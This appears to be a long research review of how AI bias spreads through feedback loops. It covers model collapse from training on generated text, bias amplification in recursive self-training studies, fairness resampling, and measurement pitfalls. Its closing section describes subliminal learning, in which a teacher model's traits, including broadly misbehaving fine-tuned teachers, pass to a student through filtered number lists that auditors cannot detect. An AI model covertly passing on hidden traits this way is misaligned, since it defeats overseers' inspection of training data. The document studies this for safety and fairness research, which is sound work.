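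Another experiment used pictures of financial managers made by Stable Diffusion, 85 percent of which showed white men. Participants picked a white man as the most likely financial manager in 32 percent of trials before seeing the pictures and in 38 percent afterwards. A control group that looked at abstract patterns showed no such increase. A balanced set of portraits would have been a better control, because the experiment can't separate the effect of the high share of white men from the effect of seeing any pictures of managers.

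People can also learn from an accurate system. In a task about moving dots, an accurate algorithm reduced participants' average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. A biased algorithm made participants' estimates more biased, and they underestimated how much it had influenced them.

Glickman and Sharot showed each step of the loop but did not run it for another round by training a second network on the participants' later answers. They also did not test how long the learned bias lasts. If it persists outside the laboratory, human raters may carry a model's bias from earlier tasks into their labels, even if they answer before seeing the model's suggestion. A developer could check for this by having people who have never used the model label some of the same examples.

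## Model collapse: training on the output of earlier models

A model's bias can also reach the next model without first changing anyone's judgement, when developers train on AI-written text collected from the web. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes how model collapse develops over many rounds of such training. The models first lose rare content and eventually produce text that has little in common with the original data. Much of what a dataset contains about small groups is rare, so losing it damages trust that a system is accurate for everyone. How bad the collapse gets depends largely on whether developers keep the older, human-written data.

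### How rare content disappears

Shumailov and colleagues attribute collapse to three kinds of error, which can build up from one model to the next. The main one is statistical. A finite sample of a model's output will miss some of what the model can produce, and the next model can't learn what is not in the sample. The second comes from the form of the model, which may be too simple for the data, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks. The third comes from the training procedure, which may reach a poor solution even with unlimited data.

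Sampling alone can remove something for good. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 texts is about a small religious community. A model learns this share exactly and writes 1,000 texts to train its successor. The chance that none of them is about the community is

(1 − 0.001)^1,000 ≈ 37%

If that happens, neither the successor nor any later model contains any information about the community. The table extends the calculation to ten rounds, with 1,000 new texts in each.

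| Share of the original texts | Expected number in 1,000 | Missing after one round | Missing after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | Almost never | Almost never |
| 1% | 10 | 0.004% | About 18% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 37% | About 84% |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 90% | About 98% |

The chance that a sample misses something depends on how many times it should appear on average, not on its percentage of the texts. If that number is k, the chance is about e^(−k), whether the sample has a thousand texts or a billion. A web-sized dataset contains millions of mentions of every large minority, so sampling will not erase any of them. It could erase a village, a custom or a rare disease that comes up only once or twice, so the model would still include the minority group, but in less detail.

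Larger groups are at risk when the software makes likely text even more likely. Suppose 30 percent of writers use a regional word and 70 percent use the standard one. If every model writes at a temperature of 0.5, which squares the odds, the regional word's share falls to 16 percent in the first model's output, 3 percent in the second's and 0.1 percent in the third's. A bigger sample would not prevent this, because the loss comes from the temperature setting rather than chance.

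The same thing happens to measurements. Suppose that software fits a normal distribution, or Gaussian, to the heights of 100 people, draws 100 new heights from it, fits a new curve to those, and so on. The usual method, maximum likelihood, picks the curve that makes the sample most probable. It measures the spread around the sample's own mean, which makes the variance 1 percent too small on average. After 100 rounds, the average variance is

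(1 − 1/100)^100 ≈ 37%

of the original. If the standard deviation was 10 centimetres, a curve with this variance has one of about 6. People at least 30 centimetres taller than average made up about 1 in 740 of the original population. If the mean has not moved, they now make up about 1 in 3 million.

Dividing by 99 instead of 100 when calculating the variance corrects this error on average. Yet Shumailov and colleagues prove that even with the correction, the variance approaches zero with probability 1. The average holds steady because a few runs end with a very large variance, which offsets the shrinkage in nearly all the others. In a typical run, about 36 percent of the variance is left after 100 rounds. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that researchers should judge collapse by what happens in a single run, since a developer can't practically repeat the whole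 process many times and average the results.

### The experiment with a language model

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a Meta language model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64 tokens. They trained the next model on these continuations, which formed a new dataset of the same size. The table shows how successive models continued a passage about the builders of old parish church towers.

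| Generation | What the model wrote about |
|---|---|
| 0 (trained on the real articles) | Churches in a revival style, with contradictory dates |
| 1 | St Peter's Basilica, in Rome or in Buenos Aires, and Pope Innocent |
| 5 | A long list of languages |
| 9 | Jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails |

Over the generations, the models generated more text that the first model would have given a high probability. They also generated some text that the first model would never have produced, so errors accumulated while the output lost variety compared with the original text.

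The size of the damage is less clear than the examples suggest. The paper describes the loss as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", but elsewhere gives the first fine-tuned model a perplexity of 34. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues reviewed an earlier version of the study. In *Position* (2025), they put the later models' perplexity 12.5 to 50 percent above the first model's and point out that it levelled off. OPT-125m had a perplexity of 115 before any fine-tuning, so even the later models had learned a good deal about Wikipedia articles.

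In a second version of the experiment, each new round of training included a random 10 percent of the original data, and the models got only slightly worse. The researchers also trained these models for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the original data may not fully explain the smaller decline.

The models generated text with beam search, which probably contributed to the decline. Beam search keeps only the most promising continuations at each step, in this case five. It therefore favours likely text, much like a low temperature, and tends to produce repetition. When the researchers penalised repeated phrases, the text became less natural in other ways and perplexity doubled.

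### Replacing old data or adding to it

In the first version of this experiment, each model's output replaced all the earlier data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared this with keeping the earlier data and adding to it. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of very simple children's stories. After each round, the latest model wrote a new dataset as large as the original. The models got steadily worse at predicting the original stories when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed as good or improved slightly when the new stories were added to the old ones.

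They explain the difference with linear regression, which predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of inputs. Each round of generated data contains new random noise. If only the latest data remain, the errors from all the rounds add up, and after n rounds the error is n times that of the first model. If all the data remain, the output added in round i makes up only 1/i of the dataset at that point. Its noise shifts the estimate by 1/i as much, and squaring the error turns this into 1/i². Relative to the first model, the total error is

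1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n² < π²/6 ≈ 1.645

The sum stays below π²/6 for any number of rounds. The table compares this policy with three others. In the third column, developers discard the old data but generate a larger set each time, so the amount of data grows as fast as under accumulation. In the last column, people supply the additional data instead of a model.

| Rounds | Replace the old data | Replace, with a larger set each round | Keep everything and add model output | Keep everything and add human data |
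|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 | 0.01 |

The third column shows that more data is not enough if none of it is original. The last two columns show how much improvement a developer can miss even when the error stays below a limit. After 100 rounds of adding model output, the developer has 100 times as much data and a slightly worse model. The same amount of human data would have reduced the error by 99 percent.

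The TinyStories experiment is also a weak test for rare content. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories at the reading level of a kindergarten child, so there was little rare content to lose, and losing it would barely change the average error. Another experiment by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, which trained image generators on photographs of faces, is more informative. Even when they kept the old data, the error still rose, though slowly. The generated faces still varied in gender, but less common details such as glasses and accessories seemed to have disappeared.

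Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, repeated the comparison in settings that Shumailov and colleagues had used, including the Gaussian. Replacing the data multiplies the average variance by 1 − 1/100 in every round when there are 100 samples. If all the data remain, round k multiplies it by 1 − 1/(100k²), so the losses soon become tiny. For n samples per round, the share of the variance that survives an unlimited number of rounds is

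sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

With 100 samples this is 98 percent, compared with 37 percent after only 100 rounds of replacement.

Training on all the accumulated data takes more computation as the data grow, so Kazdan and colleagues also tested keeping all the data but training each model on a random sample of fixed size. In five settings, including language models, the error rose faster than when models trained on all the data and more slowly than when new data replaced the old, and it usually levelled off. The share of original data in each sample keeps falling, so information found in only a few human-written texts becomes less and less likely to be included.

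### How a small share of generated data can matter

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They found that even if only 1 percent of the training data is synthetic, adding more data can stop improving the model. (*Context Collapse* (2026), a later review, gives the figure as 0.1 percent.) Their study involves a single round of training on a mixture of real and generated data. In the simplest case, with many more examples than inputs, the error on real data is roughly

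error ≈ σ²d/n + p²c²

Here n is the number of examples, d the number of inputs, σ² the noise, and p the share of generated data, while c² measures how far the pattern in the generated data is from the real one. Only the first term shrinks as the dataset grows. The table shows the error for 100 inputs, with σ² and c² both set to 1, which represents generated data of very low quality.

| Examples | No generated data | 1% generated | 10% generated |
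|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0100 | 0.0101 | 0.0200 |
| 1 million | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0101 |
| 100 million | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.0100 |

If 1 percent of the training data is model-generated, it makes almost no difference to a model trained on 10,000 examples. With 100 million examples, it accounts for nearly all of the remaining error, although that error is small. The error caused by generated data persists however large the dataset gets, as long as the generated share stays the same. It is proportional to the square of that share, so a share ten times as large raises it a hundredfold.

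This result applies to more than AI output, because Dohmatob and colleagues define synthetic data as any data whose distribution differs from the one used for testing. That would include crime records that overstate offending in one district. The second term is a statistical bias, which more data of the same kind never removes. The result assumes that the quality of the generated data stays fixed. If later models write text closer to the human original, c² falls, which lowers the floor.

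The researchers found similar patterns in language models trained on simple stories, where even moderate amounts of generated text slowed the gains from more data. They also asked whether developers could solve the problem by giving generated examples less weight. In their theory, the best weight approaches zero as the dataset grows, which amounts to discarding the generated examples, and developers can do that only if they can identify them.

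Generated data can, however, improve a model when there is little original data. Kazdan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on different mixtures of original and generated examples. With 1,024 original examples or fewer, adding some generated ones improved the model, and the best number to add was around 1,024. With more original examples, adding generated ones almost always made the model worse. This fits the formula, in which the main source of error shifts from random noise to systematic error as the dataset grows. It also suggests that generated data could help most with a language or group for which few real examples exist, provided that the model generating the data already represents that language or group well.

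### Eight definitions of collapse

Part of the dispute is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in the 28 papers they read. Under one definition, any increase in error is collapse, while under another the error has to grow without limit. Others refer to the disappearance of variety, the loss of rare data, or the appearance of content that was not in the original data.

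The same result can therefore count for or against collapse. In one experiment with a face generator, the measured error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues thought it showed that accumulating data prevents collapse, because they were asking whether the error would grow forever. If an error that rises and then levels off counts as collapse, every policy in the table of rounds leads to collapse except adding human data. Accumulation avoids collapse only if the term is reserved for error that keeps growing.

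A single proof can mix several meanings of "model collapse". Using the corrected formula for the variance, Shumailov and colleagues show that the average distance between the fitted Gaussian and the original grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this happens because the mean drifts, not because rare values disappear. Rare values do disappear in the same process, but the growing distance doesn't measure that loss.

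The definition of model collapse that matters most for bias is the loss of rare data. Schaeffer and colleagues consider a catastrophic rise in error unlikely, but they expect some rare data to be lost, often at the expense of particular groups. They do not know how much will be lost, or how fast. Most of the mathematical guarantees concern average error, and Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no work connecting the other definitions to whether data accumulate. Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo are authors of all three of the main reassuring papers, so these papers are not independent of each other.

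Schaeffer and colleagues also estimate how long a complete collapse would take. In the simple sampling model, the expected number of rounds before only one item is left is proportional to the size of the dataset multiplied by its entropy, a measure of variety. They conclude that, with about a quadrillion tokens of public text, people could train trillions of models before noticing the start of collapse. This is a good argument against the most alarming predictions, but it has little bearing on rare content, because an item expected to appear once in the next dataset has a 37 percent chance of being absent from it, however large the dataset is.

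### How much of the web AI writes

Whether model collapse affects real models depends on how much of their training data is AI-written. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (August 2026) found significant signs of AI authorship in 10 percent of 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026. The pages came from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use for pretraining. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was 35 percent.

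The gap between the two figures suggests that new pages accumulate alongside old ones. Most of what a crawler finds is still human-written. The second figure is less certain because only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a date in their code, and these are not a random sample. News sites and blogs probably date their pages more often than shops do.

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, also found a share of about 35 percent, for websites new to the Internet Archive by mid-2025. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because their figure is a year older than Pew's and the two should differ if the share has kept rising. Both teams also used detectors from the same company, Pangram, so their results may share errors.

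A detector of this kind is itself a trained model, which recognises words and phrases that AI uses more often than people do. Pew Research Center used an open version that scores each page from 0 (entirely human) to 1 (entirely AI), and counted every page that scored at least 0.2. The count includes pages that a person wrote and an AI edited. The detector also flagged around 1 percent of pages from before ChatGPT, when there was very little AI text. If that error rate also applied in July 2026, people wrote about 90 of the roughly 1,000 flagged pages.

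Judgements about single pages are less reliable than the totals. Pew ran two versions of Pangram's commercial detector on 62,370 pages, and they agreed on 96 percent of them. Their agreement beyond chance (kappa) was only 0.61, because most pages are obviously human and easy to agree on. If both versions flagged the same number of pages, each must have cleared more than a third of the pages the other flagged. Detection is harder still for short texts. Dolezal and colleagues left out any page whose longest paragraph had fewer than 100 words, and they warn that detectors may become less reliable in future.

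Dolezal and colleagues also tested whether AI text is changing what the web contains. AI-written pages were 33 percent more similar to each other in meaning than other pages were, though similarity was low for both (0.070 and 0.053, where 1 means identical). The AI-written pages' average score for positive sentiment was about twice as high (0.70 compared with 0.34). They found no significant link between the monthly share of AI text and factual errors or uniformity of style, although most Americans in their survey believed there was one.

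A model trained on these pages will learn from a narrower and more cheerful selection of text than one trained on human writing alone. The study does not show which subjects or groups get less attention as a result. Some of the difference may come from what people use AI to write. If they use it mostly for marketing, the pages would be similar and cheerful even if people had written them.

### What developers do

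No developer replaces all its data with the output of its last model. In *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) reviewed what the makers of Llama, GPT and Phi have published about their training data. They found that developers reuse older collections and add newly gathered web text, and concluded that this practice is closest to the policy of accumulating everything and training on a selection. Real conditions are better than that policy assumes in one respect, because people keep writing new text. Training sets have also grown, from 1.4 trillion tokens for the first Llama model to 15 trillion for the third.

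According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the leading developers also hold large collections from before AI text was common. Shumailov and colleagues saw this as a "first mover advantage", since a newcomer can only collect the web as it is now. Together, these facts make a complete collapse of the leading models unlikely, but the models could still gradually lose rare content, especially about recent events and places that the older collections don't cover.

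Web text comes from many models. Vu and colleagues studied several developers who each have some private data and who all train on the published output of everyone's models. A model can then learn about things missing from its own data if they appear in another model's output. A dialect that one developer neglected could return this way. But the models also become more alike, which leaves fewer sources that could correct a mistake or omission they share. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) concludes that collapse depends on whether a model learns, directly or through other models, from an unstable source. A model trained only on generated data can avoid collapse if those data come from a stable source.

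Developers also generate training data on purpose. Microsoft trained its Phi models partly on "textbooks" written by other models, and trained a later version on generated examples to fill gaps in its mathematics. The Allen Institute does something similar with Olmo 3. NVIDIA offers a tool for generating data, *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), and has published collections of invented people intended to match real-world distributions. Setting the proportions from outside statistics can keep a small group from disappearing from the data by chance, but it cannot ensure that the model describes the group's members accurately or makes them as varied as real people.

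Unlike stray web text, deliberately generated data come from a source the developer knows, and the developer can check them. For example, a program can discard wrong answers to mathematical problems. *Escaping Collapse* (Babakniya, 2025) develops a theory of how much of this kind of selection a model needs to keep improving. Such checks are harder to design for descriptions of people, because a thousand descriptions may each be acceptable but too much alike.

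Web text needs a different kind of filter. Developers already select pages for quality, and Kazdan and colleagues expect this to make real training safer than their experiments, which used no quality filter. But a quality filter does not necessarily remove AI text, which is usually fluent and correctly spelled, and it may remove unusual-looking human writing. Outsiders can seldom check the result, because reports on models released after 2023 generally leave out what the training data contained. This also damages trust that a system's faults can be found, because when a model has little information about a community, an auditor can't tell whether the web never covered it, a filter removed it, or it had already disappeared from the output of earlier models.

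An AI detector could remove generated pages more directly. At an error rate of 1 percent, it would discard few human-written pages overall, but the errors might not be spread evenly. If the detector more often mistakes the English of one region or group for AI text, filtering would remove the rare human writing it was supposed to protect. Before filtering this way, a developer should measure the error rate separately for different dialects and groups of writers, using pages written before ChatGPT was released.

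## Gender and political bias over repeated rounds of self-training

Training on generated text can strengthen common associations as well as remove rare ones. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tested whether gender bias grows when a language model is trained on biographies it wrote. They conclude that the bias increases before the model shows the usual signs of collapse, and they call this early stage "fairness collapse". If they are right, developers could miss the bias because the measures they usually watch would still look normal. The study gives good evidence that the bias grew, but weaker evidence that it grew before the usual signs appeared.

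### Five rounds of generated biographies

The researchers used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model with about half a billion parameters, and Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies that records each person's gender and profession. They selected 27,752 biographies, spread evenly over 28 professions. After training on these, the model wrote a new set of biographies, which became the training data for the next round. This continued for five rounds.

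The model generated text in two ways. In seeded generation, it received the first 30 tokens of a real biography and wrote the rest. The average biography has 78 tokens, so people had written nearly half of the resulting text. In few-shot generation, the model read three real biographies from a profession and wrote a complete new one.

The researchers also compared two training regimes. In recursive training, they continued each round from the previous round's model, so changes to its weights could build up. In iterative training, they trained the same starting model on the latest text each round, so bias could pass between rounds only through the text. As a control, they trained a model repeatedly on the original human biographies.

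### How the gap score works

To measure bias, the researchers used about 19,600 real biographies that were not in the training data. For each one, the model chose between the person's true profession and a fixed alternative, such as "paralegal" for an attorney or "physician" for a nurse. The equal opportunity gap for a profession is

g = (% of men recognised correctly) − (% of women recognised correctly)

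The overall gap score is the root mean square of the 28 gaps:

gap score = √[(g₁² + g₂² + … + g₂₈²) / 28]

Squaring prevents positive and negative gaps from cancelling out, but it also gives the largest gaps most of the weight. A single gap of 50 points would produce a score of 9.4 even if the other 27 gaps were zero.

In recursive training on seeded text, the score rose from 13.18 to 19.38 over five rounds. Attorneys and nurses account for about two-thirds of the increase in the sum of squares. The gap for attorneys grew from 20.5 to 49.0 points in favour of men, as the model mistook more female attorneys for paralegals. The gap for nurses grew from 8.8 to 42.8 points in favour of women, as the model mistook more male nurses for physicians. Without these two professions, the score would have risen only from 13.0 to 15.6. Some gaps shrank, such as the one for interior designers, which fell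 from 30.1 to 20.7 points in favour of women.

### Perplexity on a model's own text

While the gap score rose, the model's perplexity fell from 16.07 to 10.55, which normally means that a model is getting better at predicting text. But the researchers measured perplexity on each round's training data, so the text changed every time. If q is the distribution of the text and p is the model's prediction, then

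perplexity = e^(H(q) + KL(q‖p))

H(q) is the entropy of the text, a measure of its variety, and KL(q‖p) measures how far the model's predictions are from the text's true distribution. Perplexity can therefore fall because the model has improved or because the text has become more predictable. A model that repeatedly wrote the same sentence and then trained on it would have a perplexity close to 1.

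Generated text consists mostly of words that an earlier model rated as likely, so it is easy for a similar model to predict. A fairer test would measure perplexity in every round on the same unseen human biographies. The control does not provide this test, because the researchers measured its perplexity on the biographies it was training on. That perplexity fell to 12.01, probably because the model was memorising the biographies.

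### Did the bias grow before other faults appeared?

The researchers also tracked performance on MMLU, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on subjects such as law and medicine. Guessing scores about 25 percent. The table compares recursive training on generated text with the control, which had four further rounds of training on human text.

| Further rounds | Gap, seeded | Gap, few-shot | Gap, human text | MMLU, seeded | MMLU, few-shot | MMLU, human text |
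|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.18 | 13.18 | 13.18 | 42.14% | 42.14% | 42.14% |
| 1 | 15.84 | 16.36 | 12.57 | 41.97% | 40.55% | 40.31% |
| 2 | 15.37 | 18.82 | 11.31 | 39.54% | 38.80% | 38.19% |
| 3 | 15.90 | 15.64 | 12.44 | 35.54% | 29.23% | 36.29% |
| 4 | 20.37 | 13.93 | 12.57 | 33.82% | 26.85% | 34.57% |
| 5 | 19.38 | 13.45 | – | 32.08% | 24.63% | – |

The comparison with the control is the best evidence that generated text increased the bias. Across both training regimes, all 20 gap scores for models trained on generated text are higher than any score in the control.

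The first round also supports the claim about order. The gap score rose by 2.7 to 4.3 points in all four combinations of regime and text, while MMLU fell by at most 1.6 points. But in recursive seeded training, the gap then barely changed for two rounds while MMLU fell by more than 6 points. The gap increased most in the fourth round, when the model was already much worse at MMLU. By the end, the model had lost nearly 60 percent of its original margin over guessing, so "comparatively stable" seems a poor description of its performance.

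MMLU is also a poor measure of collapse in this experiment. After four further rounds, the control scored 34.57 percent and the model trained on seeded text scored 33.82 percent, so most of the decline seems to come from repeated training on short biographies, whoever wrote them.

Iterative training on few-shot text fits the claim better. Over four rounds, the gap rose from 13.18 to 19.66, while the MMLU score fell by only 2.7 points. Accuracy at identifying professions rose from 80.1 to 83.4 percent, so a developer who checked only average accuracy would have seen an improvement.

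In recursive few-shot training, the gap rose to 18.82 and then returned to 13.45. By then the model did no better than guessing on MMLU, and its accuracy on professions had dropped to 71.7 percent, so it had probably not become fairer. A gap can close because a model starts giving everyone the same answer. Suppose the model's evidence for "attorney" is, on average, one standard deviation stronger for men than for women. If the cut-off for that answer lies midway between the averages for men and women, the gap is 38 points. If the cut-off is so low that the model calls almost everyone an attorney, the gap is under 1 point, although the association with gender is just as strong. A shift in the cut-off could also widen the gap without changing the association. The study does not report accuracy for each profession, which would help show whether the association itself changed.

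Other measures of bias gave conflicting results. On the gender items of CrowS-Pairs, the recursive seeded model preferred the stereotyped sentence 57.8 percent of the time at the start, 61.3 percent after the first round and 55.6 percent at the end. On SOFA, which compares the probabilities of the same stereotypes for different gendered groups, the bias score rose from 0.509 to 1.020. The researchers did not report SOFA scores for the control, so repeated training alone might explain some of that increase.

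The study gives no margins of error, and some gaps rose and fell too erratically to show a steady build-up of bias. For physicians, for example, the gap was 5, 44 and then 12 points in the last three rounds of recursive seeded training. Proskurina and colleagues also warn that larger models may behave differently.

### Political slant in GPT-2

An earlier study suggested that bias can grow without collapse. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 American news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then wrote its own version of each article by continuing it in blocks of 64 tokens, and the next model trained on those versions. They repeated this for ten rounds and used a classifier to label the slant of the generated articles.

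GPT-2 already leaned right before fine-tuning, producing 47 percent right-leaning text, 48 percent centrist text and only about 5 percent left-leaning text. Fine-tuning on the balanced articles raised the right-leaning share to 53.7 percent, and it peaked at 67.6 percent in the sixth round. The text also became less coherent. In one example, its coherence score fell from 2.58 to 1.24 out of 3 between the first model and the last. Perplexity dropped from 6.68 to 4.23 because the last version consisted largely of repeated phrases, which are easy to predict.

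This deterioration also makes the later measurements of slant doubtful. The classifier was trained on real news articles, but by then it was scoring passages that mostly repeated "the president". It gave one of these a 58 percent probability of being right-leaning.

Wang and colleagues then tried adding a random 10 percent of the original articles in each round, or keeping all earlier data. Both methods largely prevented the decline in quality. After ten rounds, the right-leaning share was about 42 percent with either method, lower than the first model's.

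Keeping real data worked less well when the first model had trained only on centrist articles. Adding 10 percent of those articles in each round preserved the quality of the text, but the centrist share of the output rose from 72.9 to 88.2 percent. Wang and colleagues call this bias amplification because the slant became stronger than the first model's. It was not amplification in the strict sense, because the slant remained weaker than that of the human articles, all of which came from centrist outlets. The preserved articles probably pulled the model closer to this one-sided dataset.

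The researchers tested whether slant and declining quality had the same cause by looking for neurons whose weights changed along with either one across 66 versions of the model. Of 9,216 neurons, 3,243 were linked to slant and 1,033 to quality, with 389 in both groups. About 364 would be in both groups by chance, so the overlap is little evidence of a common cause. These are correlations, so they do not show that the neurons produced either change.

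### Why real data can stop collapse but not amplification

A simple calculation shows how the two can separate. Suppose that women make up 70 percent of nurses in human text, and that a model generates text at a temperature of 0.5, which squares the odds. Each round's training data contain a fixed share r of human text, and the previous model wrote the rest. If x is the share of women among nurses in one round's data, the share in the next round is

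r × 0.7 + (1 − r) × x² / [x² + (1 − x)²]

| Human text in each round | Women after one round | Women after three rounds | Women in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 10% | 83% | 97% | 97% |
| 50% | 77% | 82% | 83% |

With 10 percent human text, men always make up at least 3 percent of the nurses in the data, so every new model can learn that male nurses exist. This prevents collapse in the sense of losing content entirely, but it does not keep women's share at 70 percent, because most of the data come from a model that exaggerates that share.

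At a temperature of 1, the share would stay at 70 percent on average for any mixture. *Data Feedback Loops* similarly concludes that amplification depends closely on whether a model's outputs behave like samples from its training data. Proskurina and colleagues used a temperature of 0.9, which without human text would raise a 70 percent share to about 81 percent in five rounds. Wang and colleagues used deterministic generation, which normally means always choosing the most likely next token and so amplifies the imbalance much more.

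Wang and colleagues illustrate this kind of amplification with a simulation that drew 100,000 numbers in each round, enough to make sampling error negligible. The original data averaged 0.5, but each new model gave extra weight to values the previous one rated as likely, starting with a "pretrained" model whose average was 0.6. With unlimited data, the first three fitted models would average 0.571, 0.583 and 0.591. The fitted curve also gets narrower each time. Without the extra weight, the distribution stayed the same. Because the weighting builds amplification into the simulation, the result shows only that amplification can occur without sampling error and does not prove that language models learn this way.

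Real data can also bring bias into every round, as the centrist articles did. According to *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026), repeated training can avoid collapse despite contamination if every round includes real data. The paper also concludes that better data collection can reduce bias in the real data over time, but only if the quality of the incoming data improves fast enough. If a developer kept adding equally skewed human text, the model would avoid collapse but stay skewed.

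### Sampling to restore balance

Developers can instead choose which examples to train the next model on. Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) tested this on image models in *Fairness Feedback Loops*. In some experiments, each classifier learned from its predecessor's labels. In others, each image generator also learned from its predecessor's pictures, so errors in both the labels and the pictures could build up.

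Without intervention, small groups could disappear. In one experiment with celebrity photographs grouped by gender, the smaller group's share of the generated pictures fell to zero within ten rounds. It was hard to predict which categories would survive. A generator trained on handwritten digits drifted towards a shape like an 8, so a classifier that separated high digits from low ones labelled more and more of the generated digits as high. The researchers had also coloured the digits to create two groups, and the balance between those groups hardly changed.

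Their remedy, called STAR, tries to fill each training batch with equal numbers of pictures from every combination of group and label. For a batch of 100 pictures with two groups and two labels, each combination has a quota of 25. The software draws a pool of 125 pictures and fills as many quotas as it can. If the pool contains only 10 pictures from one combination, the software uses all 10 and fills the remaining places at random from the rest of the pool. The batch is still unequal, but usually less so than the pool. A model trained on it should produce more pictures from the scarce combinations, which makes the next round's quotas easier to fill.

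When only classifiers learned from each other, STAR reduced unfairness on the coloured digits and the celebrity photographs. It did not help with FairFace, a collection of faces balanced by race and gender, because the generator produced too few usable pictures of non-white people. When generators also learned from each other, applying STAR to the generators preserved the balance of groups and labels better than applying it only to the classifiers. But the method reuses pictures from small groups more often, so those pictures pass through more rounds of copying and mislabelling.

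Using real data for half of each training set slowed the deterioration and made the classifiers much fairer than those trained on generated data alone. STAR helped less with this mix because the real pictures, which kept their original labels, diluted its effect. A developer may therefore gain more from a good supply of human data than from a sampling rule, provided the human data include everyone.

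Wyllie and colleagues found a measurement problem much like the one with perplexity. Each classifier appeared nearly 100 percent accurate, with no gap between groups, when they compared it with the labels from its predecessor, but comparison with the original data showed that the classifiers were getting worse. The original labels are not always a fair standard either. On the coloured digits, STAR brought the groups' rates of favourable predictions closer together, but after about 15 rounds the difference in their error rates grew. The researchers had deliberately made the original labels favour one group, so a classifier that treated the groups more equally disagreed with those labels more often, and each disagreement counted as an error.

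### When bias shrinks or changes direction

Later work suggests that amplification is only one possible outcome. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1 to 2 billion parameters on tweets by US senators. They made five datasets, ranging from entirely left-wing to entirely right-wing, and ran the experiment five times with each. In every round, they trained a fresh model on a sample of all the human and generated tweets collected so far, then added its output and some new human tweets to the collection. A larger language model rated the political lean of the models' output.

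After 20 generations of models, the political lean had weakened where the human tweets were strongly left-wing or strongly right-wing, grown where they were moderately left-wing, and reversed where they were moderately right-wing. These results would all fit a drift towards a single point somewhat left of centre. That point could reflect the lean of the base models or a bias in the model that rated the tweets. GPT-2 drifted to the right in the earlier study, so the direction probably depends on the models as well as the data.

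The share of neutral tweets tended to grow, while extreme tweets from both sides became rarer. The average therefore looked less biased partly because there were fewer strong opinions. A developer who measured only the average lean would miss this loss of content.

A single round of generation can also reduce bias. In *BhashaKritika*, Manoj, Rachamalla and colleagues (2025) used several language models to turn web documents into 540 billion tokens of training text for ten Indian languages. They measured how closely words for Hindus and Muslims were associated with positive or negative words. In textbook-style Hindi text, the effect size for religious bias was 1.14, compared with 1.43 in the web documents it came from. The researchers say values above 1 usually indicate strong stereotypes, so the generated text was still far from neutral. The bias also varied with writing style, reaching 1.73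 in Hindi how-to guides.

The researchers then replaced about 20 stereotyped passages for each religious term with generated passages that reversed the stereotype. This lowered the effect size in the textbook-style text only from 1.34 to 1.29. They consider the method scalable, but it works by praising one religion and criticising the other. A developer who used enough of these passages to remove the bias would need to check that they had not created the opposite bias.

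## Subliminal learning: traits passed on through unrelated data

A model trained repeatedly on biographies it wrote can become more biased about gender, but an auditor can read the biographies and count the men and women. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues showed that a trait can also pass from one model to another through unrelated data. They instructed a language model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on these numbers chose the owl as its favourite animal much more often than before. If social biases can also spread this way, auditors would not find them by reading the training data.

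### Lists of numbers from a model told to love owls

The experiment uses a form of distillation, in which developers train one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers often use distillation to give a small, cheap model some of the abilities of a large one. The student can learn from the teacher's text or from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token.

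*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure with a love of cats as the example trait. The teacher receives an instruction such as "You love cats" and then continues lists of three-digit numbers. A program discards every answer that contains anything other than numbers and the punctuation between them. The student, a fresh copy of the same model without the instruction, trains on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The researchers then ask it 50 questions about its favourite animal.

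*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that students in the original study chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the model did before training. Traits also passed through code and step-by-step solutions to mathematical problems. Instead of giving every teacher a favourite animal, the original researchers fine-tuned some to behave badly on a wide range of subjects. Students of these teachers picked up the bad behaviour from lists of numbers, even after the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

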